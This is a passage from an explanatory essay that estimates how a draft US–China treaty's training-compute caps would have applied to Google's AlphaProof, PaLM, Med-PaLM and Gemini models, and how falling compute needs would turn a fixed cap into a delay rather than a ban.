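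However, according to the notes, this cap is for models that existed before the treaty. Google trained the prover from scratch, so if it had done all the work after the treaty took effect, the 10^24 cap might apply to the reinforcement learning instead. The run used between 6.3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it could be above or below that cap.

The result also depends on whether the proof search counts as training. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Searching for proofs to learn from is much like self-play, so it probably counts. If it didn't, the reinforcement learning compute would fall to the 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP used for parameter updates, and Google could go ahead with permission under either cap.

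The draft would also cover the extra training AlphaProof does for a single hard problem, because it changes the prover's parameters. At the largest budget, this training took between 4.0 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP for each Olympiad problem. Some of these runs may have exceeded 10^22 FLOP, in which case they would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors. All were well below the 10^23 cap. Together, however, the runs for all 258 problems took 1.0 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the cap, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count them as separate runs or one large one.

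### Compute used and compute needed

All of these comparisons are based on the compute Google used, which may be much more than it needed, most clearly for PaLM. U-PaLM matched PaLM with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the proposed cap of 10^24, and training at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would have given the same loss with roughly 6 × 10^23. The research behind that ratio came out in 2022, the same year as PaLM, so even then the cap would not necessarily have stopped Google from training a model as good as PaLM, though equal loss doesn't guarantee equal medical knowledge.

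The amount needed also falls over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. If either rate held steadily, it would take this long before a developer could match each model with 10^24 FLOP:

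| Model | Compute used (FLOP) | Years at threefold | Years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, if it took 10^26 | 10^26 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

These figures are rough, partly because progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind all of these models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Both rates also come from a period when developers could train models as large as they liked. Under a cap, they would have no new large models to distil into small ones and fewer large experiments to learn from, so efficiency might improve more slowly.

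On these figures, a fixed cap looks more like a delay than a ban, but supporters can reply that the draft treaty lets its technical body change the thresholds. In an urgent case, the body's director could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. The team also wants inspectors to evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the technical body would notice if smaller training runs were producing more capable models.

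If the cap fell as fast as efficiency improved, abilities out of reach at the start would stay out of reach. The cap would also soon rule out much smaller projects. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would drop below the 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of AlphaProof's pretraining in just under two years if it fell threefold a year, or in about 14 months if it fell sixfold a year.

Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on this indefinitely, because the limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, which they think it would be wrong to monitor even if it were possible. That is their main reason for also restricting research on algorithms.

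Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so regulators would have to either supervise far more models or raise the reporting threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a model can be dangerous with less compute. But the Act's strictest duties are aimed at the most advanced models, and those have mostly been getting larger, which is a reason to raise it.

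With the cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP, Google could probably have built something like Med-PaLM at most a year later than it did, and perhaps with no delay. If the cap had fallen as fast as training efficiency improved, Google would have had to improve efficiency faster than the general trend or persuade both governments to grant a medical exception.
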